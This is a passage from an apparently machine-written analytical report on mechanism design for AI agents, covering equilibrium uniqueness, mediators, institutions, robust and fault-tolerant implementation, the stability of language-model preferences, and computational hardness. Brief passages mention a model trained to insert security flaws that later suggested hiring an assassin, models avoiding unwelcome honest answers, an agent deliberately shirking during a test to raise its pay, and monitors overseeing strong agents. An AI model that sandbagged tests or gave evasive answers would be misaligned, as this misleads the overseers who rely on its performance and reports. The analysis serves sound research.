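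The result counts against the view that the first good equilibrium a designer finds is enough, but it is not a full alternative. Iakovlev sets aside equilibria in which the agent always sends the same message, because his mechanisms cannot remove them. He extends the audit example to show that, with three or more states, any mechanism with a fully honest equilibrium may also have a less informative one. His model has a single agent, so its theorems do not apply directly to peer scoring, where each agent's reward depends on the other's report.

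### Telling the agents which equilibrium to play

Supporters of partial implementation can reply that AI agents take instructions, so the designer does not have to leave the choice of equilibrium to chance. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz argue for mediators that coordinate the owners of agents earlier, when the owners decide which agents to deploy.

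In one of their examples, two owners choose whether their agents will negotiate in ordinary language or in structured messages. If both choose ordinary language, owner 1 gets 5 and owner 2 gets 3. If both choose structured messages, the payoffs are reversed, and if the formats differ, each owner loses 2. In one equilibrium, both owners randomize. They then choose different formats slightly more than half the time, and their expected total payoff is about 1.8, compared with 8 when the formats match.

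A mediator can toss a coin and recommend the same format to both owners. An owner who expects the other to follow the recommendation gets 5 or 3 by following it too, and loses 2 otherwise. So following it is an equilibrium, in which each owner averages 4. But the old equilibria remain. If owner 1 expects owner 2 to ignore the coin and always choose structured messages, owner 1 should do the same. To remove this risk, Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest promising payments for mismatched choices that would make one format the dominant strategy for both owners, which is again unique implementation.

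Their case study uses data from bargaining between pairs of language models. They treat the choice among 13 models as a game between two owners and calculate its equilibria from the models' average results. Restricting both owners to Google's Gemini models, excluding Gemini 1.5 Flash, raises the total payoff by about 11 percent. If Flash is allowed, there is a second equilibrium in which both owners choose it, and the total is lower than with no restriction. A mediator that recommends a pair of models, and gives the owners vouchers if both comply, raises the total by about 30 percent. The vouchers cost about 10 percent of the original total. These gains are calculated, and no owner in the study received a recommendation, so the study doesn't show whether owners would follow one.

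Training gives a developer more control than a recommendation does. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments by Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), who ranked pairs of answers by peer score and trained a language model on the rankings. This recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost through earlier training to deceive, which suggests that peer scoring can lead to honest answers in practice, even if the theory allows other outcomes. But a developer can train only her own agents, and an agent trained to tell the truth among honest partners may later meet one that always reports L.

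How confident an agent must be that others will follow a recommendation depends on what it loses if they don't. In the two-agent contract with bonuses of 2.1 each, the principal's announcement must make each agent more than about 92 percent sure that the other will obey. But each agent gets 0.89 if both work and only 0.42 if both shirk, so neither has a reason to want the announcement to fail.

An owner who writes the instructions for both agents might well reach that level of confidence. It would be harder among agents with different owners, who may have told them to ignore messages from anyone else. Larger groups also need more reliable members. If each of nine partners obeys 99 percent of the time, independently of the rest, all nine obey about 91 percent of the time, which is too low for an agent that needs 92 percent.

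### Relying on institutions instead

The second alternative to unique implementation starts from doubts about equilibrium itself. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, accept that there is some reason to think economic models describe AI agents. Developers build these agents to optimize, and experiments have found language models whose choices look like those of the textbook rational agent. But other researchers dispute that language models have stable preferences, and evidence about one generation of models may not hold for the next. Hadfield and Koh add that small differences between people and AI agents can become large once many agents respond to each other. They also note, citing *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 survey by Hammond and colleagues, that few benchmarks measure how agents perform in groups.

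An agent's goals are another source of doubt. Developers cannot write down everything they want, just as people who sign a contract cannot foresee every case. Hadfield and Koh mention a language model that researchers had trained to put security flaws into code. The model then suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin, which the original model did not do. A designer who had studied only the model's coding would have had no reason to include that behaviour among its possible objectives.

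Software agents may also be able to read each other's code, which the standard definitions leave out. In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma played once, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. If each player is a program that can read the other's code, it can cooperate when the other is an exact copy of itself and defect otherwise. Two such programs cooperate, and neither owner gains by submitting a different one, so cooperation is also an equilibrium. This is good for the players, but a proof of uniqueness for ordinary agents may fail for agents that can inspect each other.

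Hadfield and Koh call for new methods and ask whether new equilibrium concepts are necessary, but they do not conclude that economists should give up on equilibrium. Koh also co-wrote the peer-scoring paper, so these views do not belong to separate camps.

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto go further towards an institutional programme. They consider linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another, and define permeability as how easily events in those markets could affect the human economy. They expect such markets to emerge by accident and to be highly permeable unless somebody intervenes.

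They worry most about speed. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people will often be unable to step in, and safeguards have to be in place beforehand. As a warning, they cite the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading appears to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. They also stress that each agent's behaviour changes the environment for the others, and that no single party may be able to see the whole system. Safeguards must therefore allow for behaviour that appears only with new models, as well as known weaknesses such as false statements and openness to manipulation.

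Tomašev and colleagues propose verifiable credentials to help agents and their owners decide whom to trust. They would partly isolate markets to keep a failure from spreading, and a separate currency for agents, with oversight of its exchange for ordinary money, could add another barrier. They would combine these measures with legal and technical ways to hold participants accountable. They also recommend auctions for allocating resources, so they do not reject mechanism design.

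Some measures of this kind work without any prediction of how agents will behave. If an agent can spend at most 100 in one transaction and make at most 50 transactions a day, it cannot spend more than 5,000 of its owner's money in a day. This limit holds whether the agent is rational, confused or under an attacker's control, whereas a guarantee about equilibria no longer applies once agents stop playing an equilibrium.

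### Institutions have equilibria too

Most other institutional tools work by changing what agents or their owners stand to gain, so they create games of their own. Suppose, for example, that a liability rule lets the principal in the two-agent contract fine each agent when the project fails, which she could not do before. Success then earns an agent its bonus and spares it the fine, so its incentive to work depends on the sum of the two.

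If both bonuses stay at 2.1 and the fine is 1, the bonus and fine sum to 3.1. An agent whose partner shirks would add 0.2 × 3.1 = 0.62 to its expected payoff by working, at a cost of 1, so "both shirk" is still an equilibrium. A fine of 3 raises the sum to 5.1 and the gain from working to 1.02, which makes working a dominant strategy for both agents. The principal expects to pay 3.78 in bonuses and collect 0.60 in fines, for a net cost of 3.18. That is about half of what the guarantee cost her without liability, and she can treat the agents equally. Each agent's expected payoff, after the cost of working, is still positive at 0.59.

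Liability can therefore make a unique-implementation guarantee much cheaper, but only if the fine is large enough, and the principal has to do an equilibrium calculation to find out how large. She also needs to know who owns the agents and be able to collect the fine from those owners.

Reputation has the same problem as peer scoring. If two agents rate each other after every deal and retaliate against bad ratings, they may settle on giving top marks however the deal went. Even the spending limit depends on knowing who owns each account. An owner who can open ten accounts can raise the daily maximum from 5,000 to 50,000, and the limit gives the owner a reason to do so.

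Isolating agent markets is also a problem of incentives, as Tomašev and colleagues recognize. No single actor controls the permeability of these markets, so limiting it requires many parties to act together. A firm that connects its agents to the wider economy may keep the profit while everyone shares the risk of a crash. Institutions can change the game that agents and their owners play, and they can cap some losses, but a designer still has to work out which equilibria the new game has.

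### Where the three views part

Supporters of unique implementation, of one good equilibrium, and of institutions disagree on five points. One is how to handle unknown objectives. The two-agent contract requires the principal to know the cost of effort, and peer scoring requires the designer to know what each type believes about the others. A spending limit requires neither. Another is how much computation the agents must do. An agent given a recommendation only has to check that following it is best if the others do, whereas the unequal bonuses work only if agent 2 reasons about agent 1.

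The views also differ on how to handle collusion. A designer can try to make side contracts unprofitable, trust the agents to follow her recommendation, or pay someone to watch them. Changing populations are a particular problem for recommendations and training, which may not reach newcomers, but they can also invalidate a guarantee that depends on a fixed number of agents. Finally, peer scoring relies as heavily as many unique-implementation mechanisms do on punishments that are promised but should never need to be carried out, and supporters of institutions have to explain who would enforce such punishments against an agent with no assets.

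## When designers do not know what the agents want

A designer can be ignorant of the agents' objectives in three ways. She may know the possible objectives but not which one a given agent has. For example, she may know that effort costs an agent either 1 or 2, but not which. Ordinary implementation theory allows for this. Her list of possible objectives may also be incomplete, omitting, for instance, the objective of an agent that gains when the project fails. Or an agent may have no stable objective, in which case no list describes it. Theory can help in each case, but the less the designer knows, the weaker the guarantees it can offer.

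### Paying to cover a range of costs

Suppose the principal in the two-agent contract offers bonuses of 5.1 and 2.1 because she believes that effort costs each agent 1, but agent 1's true cost is 1.3. Working alone is worth only 1.02 to agent 1, so "both shirk" is an equilibrium again. Underestimating the cost by little more than 2 percent would have been enough to cause this. "Both work" also remains an equilibrium, because agent 1's effort is worth 2.55 to it when agent 2 works.

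As long as both agents work, the project succeeds nine times in ten whether or not the principal's estimate is right, so she may never notice an error.

Agent 2's doubt about agent 1's cost can break the guarantee even when the designer's estimate is correct. At a bonus of 2.1, agent 2 works only if it is more than about 92 percent sure that agent 1 will work. Suppose agent 1's cost is 1, but agent 2 thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is 1.3. Then, in one equilibrium, agent 2 shirks, agent 1 works alone, and the project succeeds 40 percent of the time.

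To cover costs of up to 2 for both agents, the principal must double the bonuses to slightly more than 10 and 4. Her expected bill rises from 6.3 to 12.6, whatever the true costs are. If success is worth 20 to her, she keeps 5.4 on average, compared with 4 if she offers no bonuses. If success is worth less than 18, she should offer none.

Covering the whole range is therefore not always sensible. Suppose only agent 1's cost is uncertain, it is either 1 or 2, and success is worth 20. If agent 2 knows agent 1's cost, covering a cost of 2 is worthwhile only when its probability is above about one half, even for a principal who always expects the worst equilibrium. If agent 2 is as unsure as the principal, covering a cost of 2 is worthwhile as soon as its probability passes 8 percent, because agent 2's uncertainty can then make the cheaper contract fail.

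The principal could ask the agents what effort costs them, but an agent whose bonus rises with its answer would answer 2. Hadfield and Koh point out that people who delegate bargaining often want a negotiator who is less desperate to agree than they are, and that they can choose an AI agent's preferences quite freely. An owner might likewise give an agent a real aversion to effort to qualify for a larger bonus. The range of effort costs the principal has to cover would then depend partly on how large a bonus she offers.

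### Guarantees that hold whatever the agents believe

A designer usually knows the agents' beliefs about each other even less well than their costs. In *Robust Implementation*, Bergemann and Morris (2003) asked what she can fully implement without knowing those beliefs. They used ex post equilibrium, in which no agent would want to change its strategy even after learning everyone else's private information.

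Bergemann and Morris show that full implementation in this sense requires a condition they call ex post monotonicity. For every pattern of false reports that would change the outcome, some agent must prefer some alternative outcome when the others are lying in this way, but must not prefer that alternative, whatever its own information, if their reports are true. The designer can then reward the agent for exposing the lie without tempting it to make false accusations. The condition is also sufficient in what they call economic environments, where, roughly, at least two agents would always rather have some other outcome.

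Robust implementation is stricter because it requires every equilibrium to give the right outcome whatever the agents believe about each other's information, about each other's beliefs, and so on. Makihara (2026), in *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities*, explains that this can fail outright and typically requires one of three restrictive assumptions: private values, meaning that each agent's payoff depends only on its own information; a limit on how strongly payoffs depend on other agents' information; or monetary transfers.

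A calculation shows where such a limit comes from. Suppose n agents share a dataset, and an operator decides how much of it to buy. Agent i has a private signal s(i) about the data's usefulness and values each unit at s(i) plus γ times the sum of the others' signals. The operator buys an amount proportional to the sum of the reports, and sets quadratic payments that make truth the best report for any agent whose partners are truthful. Agent i's best report is then

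m(i) = s(i) + γ × [sum of s(j) − m(j) over the other agents]

An agent that expects the others to understate will overstate to compensate. Suppose no report can be wrong by more than 1. Then no agent has a reason to be wrong by more than γ(n − 1). Once all the agents realize this, none has a reason to be wrong by more than the square of that number, and so on. If γ(n − 1) is less than 1, the largest possible error shrinks to zero, so every agent reports truthfully whatever it believes about the others. With two agents and γ = 0.5, this error halves at each step. With three agents and the same γ, it never shrinks. One agent may overstate by 1 because it expects both others to understate by 1, and it expects that because it thinks they are compensating for overstatements they expect in turn.

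So γ must be below 1/(n − 1), which is 0.5 for three agents but only about 0.01 for a hundred. In the two-agent contract, each agent's cost concerns only itself, so γ is zero and the condition always holds. The condition matters when many agents assess the same thing, such as whether a piece of code is safe to run.

Makihara found a way to meet the robust standard without payments. A principal wants to give a good to the agent that values it most, and every agent benefits somewhat when a higher-value agent receives it. Each agent sees its own valuation and those of its neighbours in a network. Makihara proves that a mechanism can pick the right recipient in every equilibrium, under any beliefs, if and only if at least two agents are linked to everyone else. The mechanism uses these two agents to check each other by withholding some of the good when their reports conflict. If the agents never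 play weakly dominated strategies, one such agent is enough. A designer who knows little about the agents therefore needs some of them to know a great deal about the rest, which is rare among strangers in an open market.

### An equilibrium that no robust mechanism removes

Even with private values, robust mechanisms can have a second equilibrium that is hard to eliminate. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Brown, Park and Velez, 2026) gives an example in which a principal hires two workers, each of whom may be an expert or a beginner. She wants to pay experts more, give a delicate task to an expert if there is one, and have workers with the same skill share the tasks. The table shows what a worker gets if the principal asks each worker which type they are.

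| | Other worker reports "beginner" | Other worker reports "expert" |
|---|---|---|
| Reports "beginner" | Expert gets 1, beginner gets 2 | Expert gets 0, beginner gets 4 |
| Reports "expert" | Expert gets 2, beginner gets 2 | Expert gets 4, beginner gets 4 |

An expert always does better by telling the truth. A beginner gets the same from either report, so claiming to be an expert is also a dominant strategy. If every worker claims to be an expert, two beginners get 4 each instead of 2, an expert paired with a beginner gets 4 instead of 2, and only the principal is worse off.

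The principal cannot avoid this problem by designing cleverer questions. Brown and colleagues describe this limit, which they credit to the economist Rafael Repullo (1985). Suppose each agent's payoff depends only on its own type, and asking for types directly has a second ex post equilibrium in which some types misreport. Then any mechanism that achieves the principal's goal in ex post equilibrium has another ex post equilibrium that produces the same outcome as those misreports.

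The proof starts with any mechanism that achieves the goal, in which each type has a message to send. Suppose every beginner sends the expert's message instead. The other worker's message is still one that some honest worker would send, so no reply to it is better for a beginner than the beginner's message. But the expert's message leads to an outcome that a beginner likes just as much, so the beginner has no reason to switch to another message.

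The result does not apply when lying always leaves the liar worse off. The principal could pay beginners slightly extra for honesty, but she would then be implementing a slightly different goal.

In a laboratory experiment with 159 people, Brown and colleagues tested another way to break the tie. Some workers had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert", while others chose between neutral labels. The explicit statements moved play away from the workers' preferred equilibrium and towards the truth. Adding an option that stopped the false claim from being a dominant strategy had a smaller effect. Whether explicit statements would also work on AI agents depends on how averse their training has made them to saying false things. That aversion is part of their objectives, so the designer may not know it either.

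### A unique equilibrium in the wrong place

A designer can also get a unique equilibrium by assuming she knows how the agents' objectives are related. Bergemann and colleagues do this with what they call coupled rewards. In their model, two agents observe a state of the world, θ, and each picks a number. The human wants both numbers to equal θ, and her loss is the sum of the two squared errors. Agent i would rather pick θ + b(i), where b(i) is its bias.

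The human observes neither bias, but everyone knows that the pair lies on a curve, b(2) = f(b(1)), where f is continuous, strictly decreasing and passes through zero. The agents are therefore biased in opposite directions, and each can work out the other's bias from its own. The human gives each agent a reward that depends only on D, the difference between the two numbers. On a decreasing curve, only one pair of biases has any given difference, so the agents' disagreement reveals both biases and the rewards can cancel them. Bergemann and colleagues prove that there is exactly one Nash equilibrium for each state and each pair of biases on the curve. The loss is η²(b(2) − b(1))²/2, where η is a positive number that the human can make as small as she likes.

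The following calculation applies their formula to the line b(2) = −b(1), with η = 0.1. Both agents' rewards then reduce to −4.5 × D², a simple penalty for disagreeing. Each agent balances this penalty against the pull of its own bias. In equilibrium, their two errors add up to b(1) + b(2) and differ by 0.1 × (b(2) − b(1)), so the human's loss is

(b(1) + b(2))²/2 + 0.01 × (b(2) − b(1))²/2

The penalty does not depend on the true biases, so the same calculation shows what happens when the designer has assumed the wrong line.

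| True biases | On the assumed line? | Errors in equilibrium | Loss with the rewards | Loss without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | Yes | 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 1 and −0.5 | No | 0.325 and 0.175 | 0.136 | 1.25 |
| 1 and 1 | No | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |

The equilibrium is unique in every row. In the first row, the designer can bring the loss as close to zero as she wants by reducing η. In the second, the loss cannot fall below 0.125, because the penalty makes the agents agree with each other but not with the human. In the third, the agents agree with each other from the start, and the rewards achieve nothing. A designer who has proved uniqueness can predict which outcome the agents will reach if her assumptions hold, but that outcome may still be the wrong one.

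The calculation assumes that each agent knows the other's true bias. If the agents in the second row also wrongly trusted the line, agent 1 would expect its partner's bias to be −1, and agent 2 would expect its partner's to be 0.5. Their errors would then be 0.1 and −0.05, and the initial loss would be only about 0.013. But if each kept responding to the other's latest number, they would drift to the equilibrium in the table.

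Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that real biases may not lie on any curve, in which case their rewards can't achieve the ideal. They leave robust full implementation to future work.

Another of their designs requires less knowledge. The human wants a strong agent's action to match a state between 0 and 1. A weak monitor can see the strong agent's bias but has a bias of its own, and the human knows only an upper limit on the monitor's bias. She gives the monitor a menu of reward schedules, one for each value of the strong agent's bias that it might report. Each schedule exactly cancels the reported bias. It also permits two extreme actions, rewarded so that the strong agent chooses one of them only if the report was false.

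Suppose the monitor wants every action to be 0.1 too high, and one of the extreme actions is 1.8. If the monitor reports honestly, its loss is 0.01. If it understates the strong agent's bias by 0.1, it gets its favourite action in nine-tenths of states, but in the rest the strong agent takes the action 1.8. The monitor's average loss across all states then rises to about 0.056. Bergemann and colleagues prove that honesty is the monitor's only best choice for any bias within the limit, provided the extreme actions are far enough away.

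The monitor must still judge the strong agent's bias correctly. If it makes an honest error of 0.1, the same jumps occur, and the human loses about 0.081, nearly as much as the 0.083 or so she would lose by ignoring both agents and always choosing 0.5.

### Whether language models have stable objectives

These designs all rely on the assumption that each agent has a fixed objective, even if the designer cannot see it. Recent tests of this assumption in language models have had mixed results.

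*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports some of the more favourable results. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, to choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. After correcting for the order of the options, they found that every model consistently favoured investments with a higher return and a lower risk, though some models were more averse to risk than others. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, were rare.

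But irrelevant details changed how strongly the models preferred one option to another. Buchanan and Foster added a third investment that was clearly worse than one already on offer, which should not change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. On a scale where 1 means no effect, the models scored between 0.122 and 0.920. An option's position on the list also mattered. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking is fairly stable but the intensity of its preferences is not, and that this instability affects its choices only when it is close to indifferent.

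This weakness is a problem for the cheapest unique-implementation contracts because they are designed to leave agents close to indifferent. At a bonus of 5.1, agent 1 gains only 0.02 by working alone, so a change in the wording of the offer might change its decision. A principal wanting a 20 percent margin would have to offer bonuses of 6 and 2.4, which would raise her expected payment from 6.3 to about 7.6.

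Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found deeper inconsistencies. They asked seven open-weight models (models whose internal parameters are public) to compare pairs of jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives. If a model applies one ranking with random error, and usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule far more than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of the question stayed the same. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

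Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model picks one of several internally consistent rankings at random for each answer. This kind of mixture often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. For the moral choices, they estimated that the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to almost 5 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Their description is statistical, and they do not claim that the models contain separate rankings.

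For a contract designer, a mixture is worse than a constant error of the same average size. Suppose agent 1 acts as if effort costs 1 in nine cases out of ten and 1.3 in the tenth. Its average cost is 1.03, and a principal who measured that average might think a bonus of 5.2 was safe. But agent 1 would work alone only nine times in ten, which is too seldom to guarantee that agent 2 works for a bonus of 2.1. To restore the guarantee without paying agent 2 more, the principal would have to pay agent 1 more than 6.5 to cover its highest cost.

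More capable models may be more predictable. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports tests in which 20 models had to choose tasks and then perform them. The more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. But some of the preferences were ones a designer might not think to list. The models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. A principal who measured the cost of effort on creative work could therefore set the bonuses too low for routine work.

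Test results may not carry over to a new setting either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject, and recommends treating them as diagnostics of a particular system, not as evidence of a stable utility function. Bergemann and colleagues accept that measured preferences can depend on the prompt and suggest reading their theorems as conditional on it. That is reasonable for a developer who writes the prompt, but in a market each owner writes a different prompt and can change it at any time. Hadfield and Koh add that an agent might change its preferences during a game if that would serve its current ones.

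A developer who controls an agent's training can reduce uncertainty about its preferences by training it towards chosen ones. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its later choices closely matched the targets. An outside designer who receives agents from many owners cannot do this.

### Tolerating agents that might do anything

If some agents have objectives outside the designer's list, or none at all, the designer can protect the mechanism from a limited number of such agents instead of trying to predict them. Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, calls these agents faulty. They may be making mistakes, trying to wreck the mechanism, or pursuing preferences nobody else knows. The designer and the other agents know only that at most k agents are faulty.

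Eliaz defines a k-fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies in which each agent's strategy is a best response no matter which k or fewer other agents are faulty or what they do, as long as the rest follow their strategies. When k is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When k is the number of other agents, every strategy must be weakly dominant. A mechanism implements the designer's goal in Eliaz's sense if these equilibria produce exactly the outcomes she wants and the outcome is still one she wants when up to k agents abandon their strategies.

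He proves that this is possible under the following conditions:

- There are at least three agents, and k is less than n/2 − 1, where n is the number of agents.
- The agents know one another's preferences, apart from those of the faulty ones, although the designer does not.
- The goal gives no single agent a veto. If all the agents, or all but one, rank an outcome first, it must be among the outcomes the designer wants.
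- The goal satisfies k-monotonicity, a relative of the condition Maskin found for Nash implementation. Under Maskin's condition, an outcome chosen in one state must still be chosen in any other state where it has not fallen in any agent's ranking.

The limit on k ensures that an agent cannot form a majority by joining all the faulty ones. A group of five can tolerate one faulty agent and a group of ten can tolerate three, but a group of four cannot tolerate any. Such a limit is hard to justify when many agents run on the same model, because whatever makes one of them faulty may affect them all.

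The two-agent contract is too small for Eliaz's theorem, but it shows why he needs both parts of his definition. Bonuses slightly above 5 for each agent make working dominant, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other agent does. If one agent is faulty and shirks anyway, the bonuses still give the other a reason to work, but the chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.4.

A designer might accept a worse outcome when something goes wrong, as long as it is not disastrous. In *Safe Implementation*, Gavan and Penta let her specify a second, larger set of acceptable outcomes for each state. Every equilibrium must give an outcome she wants, and any departure from it by up to k agents must still lead to an acceptable one. This limits how she can punish departures, because the punishments must also be acceptable outcomes. Which punishments are acceptable may also depend on the information she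 is trying to extract.

Gavan and Penta show that in some economic settings the designer can get this extra safety by giving up little or nothing. But they also prove that when the range of possible preferences is rich enough, no mechanism can meet plausible safety requirements, whatever solution concept she assumes. Widening the list of objectives to allow for strange agents can therefore leave the designer with no safe mechanism.

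### Learning what the agents respond to

A designer who meets the same agents many times could instead start cautiously and learn. In *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) study a principal who pays a group of agents to label images. Examining an image takes effort. The principal never sees the correct labels, so she can only compare the agents' reports with one another, as in peer scoring. At first, she does not know how closely the agents' observations are related, so she cannot tell how much she must pay them to report honestly.

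Their mechanism begins with payments large enough to make honesty worthwhile under every possibility the data have not yet ruled out. As more reports come in, it narrows the possibilities and cuts the payments. It pays more in total than a principal who knew everything from the start would, and this extra cost grows roughly in proportion to N√T, where N is the number of agents and T the number of tasks. A hundred times as many tasks therefore means about ten times the extra cost, or a tenth as much per task. Han and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no adaptive mechanism can do better in the long run.

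The mechanism learns what the agents believe but not what they want. Han and colleagues assume that every agent wants as much money as possible, cares only about the current round and faces the same kind of task throughout. Honesty is also only one equilibrium, because the proof assumes that the other agents are honest. For example, all the agents could consistently swap two labels, and Han and colleagues note that no peer-scoring mechanism can rule this out if it starts without knowledge of the probabilities.

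Learning is even harder in the two-agent contract. The principal needs to know whether agent 1 would work alone, but she learns nothing about that while both agents work. If she gradually cut agent 1's bonus, it would keep working until the bonus fell to 2, far below the 5 needed for uniqueness. To find out, she would have to stop paying agent 2, let it shirk and watch how often the project succeeds. Distinguishing a success rate of 0.4 from one of 0.2, with a 5 percent risk of error either way, takes about 54 rounds. If success is worth 20 to her, each round costs her about 5.6 compared with having both agents work, or about 300 in total.

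Agent 1 could also spoil the test by shirking during it, which would lose it 0.02 a round. If the principal then concluded that agent 1's cost was 2 and raised its bonus from 5.1 to 10.1, agent 1 would gain 4.5 in every later round. Han and colleagues rule this out by assuming that agents ignore the future, but an agent whose owner wants the most money over a year has a strong reason to shirk during the test.

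## Whether designers and agents can compute what the guarantee requires

A designer who knows every agent's preferences still has to find rules that lead to the right outcome. Someone then has to check that the rules leave no bad equilibrium, and the agents have to work out how to play. In the two-agent contract, each of these tasks takes a few lines of arithmetic. In larger mechanisms, they become difficult for different reasons, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others. For example, a designer can prove that an equilibrium is unique, but the agents may never find it.

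### Checking for other equilibria

A bad equilibrium can be hard to find even when the checker has the full table of payoffs. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved that it is co-NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has only one Nash equilibrium, so no known method is fast on every game, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A later construction by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm turns any logical formula into a two-player game with one obvious equilibrium. The game has another equilibrium exactly when some assignment of "true" and "false" to the formula's variables makes the formula true. A fast test for uniqueness would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether any logical formula can be made true.

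The players randomize in the extra equilibria of that construction. If agents never randomize, the checker can go through the table and test whether any agent would gain by changing its own action in each combination. The two-agent contract has four combinations, but the number doubles with each extra agent who can work or shirk, so ten agents have 1,024 and thirty have more than a billion.

### Finding a mechanism

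Thielen and Krumke (2009), in *Complexity of Strong Implementability*, studied how hard it is for a designer to determine whether any mechanism with payments can fully implement a given goal. In their setting, each agent knows its own type and everyone knows how likely each combination of types is. The revelation principle makes the same question easy to answer for partial implementation. For full implementation, they proved that the question can be answered using a polynomial amount of memory, though the computation may take a very long time. They conjecture that this problem is as hard as any that can be solved with polynomial memory. It is easy when there is only one agent.

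In their procedure, the designer starts with a mechanism in which agents report their types and truth-telling is an equilibrium. She then looks for bad equilibria and tries to break each one with a "flag", an extra message for one agent. The agent must gain by sending the flag in the bad equilibrium but must never gain by sending it when the others tell the truth, as under Bergemann and Morris's ex post monotonicity. The designer can fully implement her goal if and only if, for some such mechanism, every bad equilibrium has a flag. She adds other messages to ensure that no new equilibrium arises in which an agent sends a flag.

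The peer-scoring example from Bergemann and colleagues shows how a flag works. In its bad equilibrium, agent 1 always reported L and agent 2 always reported H, which gave agent 2 a score of 1/9. Suppose agent 2 can send a flag that earns 1 if agent 1 reports L and 0 if agent 1 reports H. In the bad equilibrium, agent 2 prefers the flag because it earns 1 instead of 1/9. If agent 1 is honest, an H agent expects only 1/3 from the flag instead of 5/9 from reporting truthfully, and an L agent gets 0 instead of 1, so neither uses it.

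A single flag is easy to find, but the designer has to consider every bad equilibrium. If four agents each have five possible types, each agent has 3,125 strategies for choosing which type to report given its true type. The four agents' strategies can be combined in about 95 trillion ways, any of which might be a bad equilibrium.

In continuing interactions, a designer may also be unable to remove every bad equilibrium. *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023) considers agents that act together for an unlimited number of rounds, such as robots moving around a shared grid. Each agent puts a goal, such as never crashing, ahead of keeping its average costs low. A principal taxes actions to try to make her own goal hold in at least one equilibrium or, more ambitiously, in all of them. But no tax can make an agent give up its goal, so she cannot remove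 a bad equilibrium if every deviation from it would make the deviating agent fail to meet its goal.

Hyland and colleagues show that taxes that depend on the history of play can achieve more than fixed taxes. For example, a principal might charge a robot for using the same corridor twice in a row but not for using it once. However, even without costs or taxes, deciding whether such a game has any equilibrium is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the game's description. This is partly because a short logical formula can describe very complicated behaviour.

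The results measure difficulty against different things:

| Question | What counts as the size of the problem | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Does a two-player game have only one Nash equilibrium? | The payoff table | co-NP-hard |
| Can any mechanism with payments fully implement the goal? | The agents' valuations for every combination of types | Polynomial memory is enough; the exact difficulty is open |
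| Does a concurrent game without costs have any equilibrium? | The states, actions and logical goals | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Does strict iterated dominance leave a single outcome? | The payoff table | Polynomial time |

### Choosing games that are easy to check

The last row matters most to a designer, because she chooses the game. To check whether a strategy is strictly dominated, she solves a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers handle quickly. Each round deletes at least one strategy, so there cannot be more rounds than strategies. The order of deletion does not affect the result. If one outcome is left, it is the only Nash equilibrium, even if agents can randomize. Under weak dominance, the order of deletion can change what is left, and Conitzer and Sandholm showed that deciding whether some order leaves a single outcome is NP-complete.

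The designer can also shorten her search for the cheapest order in a divide-and-conquer contract. An agent's bonus depends only on which agents come before it, not on their order, so she can build up groups one agent at a time instead of comparing every order. This takes 5,120 bonus calculations for ten agents and about 16 billion for thirty, which is still feasible, but sixty agents would require about 35 billion billion, which is not. As long as the agents' efforts are complements, every order gives a unique equilibrium, so failing to find the cheapest one only raises the bonuses she pays.

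The hardness results therefore rule out a method that works quickly for every set of rules, but they do not show that a particular market is too hard to design. They are a more serious obstacle when someone other than the designer has written the rules, or when agents can add contracts and side agreements that the designer did not plan for.

### Letting a neural network write the rules

Another way to avoid the search is to train a neural network to design the incentives. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, did this for two-player games with between two and sixteen actions per player. One network proposes the rules, and a second, already trained, predicts how agents will play under them. Training uses these predictions to adjust the first network's proposals. Once trained, the first network can propose rules for new games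 without starting again.

The method requires a single prediction for each game. Thoma and colleagues get one from correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each agent and no agent gains by disobeying. They also use a looser version in which agents must decide whether to obey before they hear the recommendation. A game usually has many such equilibria, so the second network picks the one with the highest entropy, roughly the most random. This makes the prediction unique but doesn't remove the other equilibria from the game.

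The two-agent contract with bonuses of 2.1 each shows the difference. This report applied the highest-entropy rule to it, without the small tolerance that Thoma and colleagues allow. Under that rule, both agents work 53 percent of the time, both shirk 37 percent of the time, and only one works the rest of the time, so the project succeeds about 59 percent of the time. This prediction is less optimistic than assuming the best equilibrium, but it doesn't rule out the worst, since the agents could still settle on either always working or always shirking.

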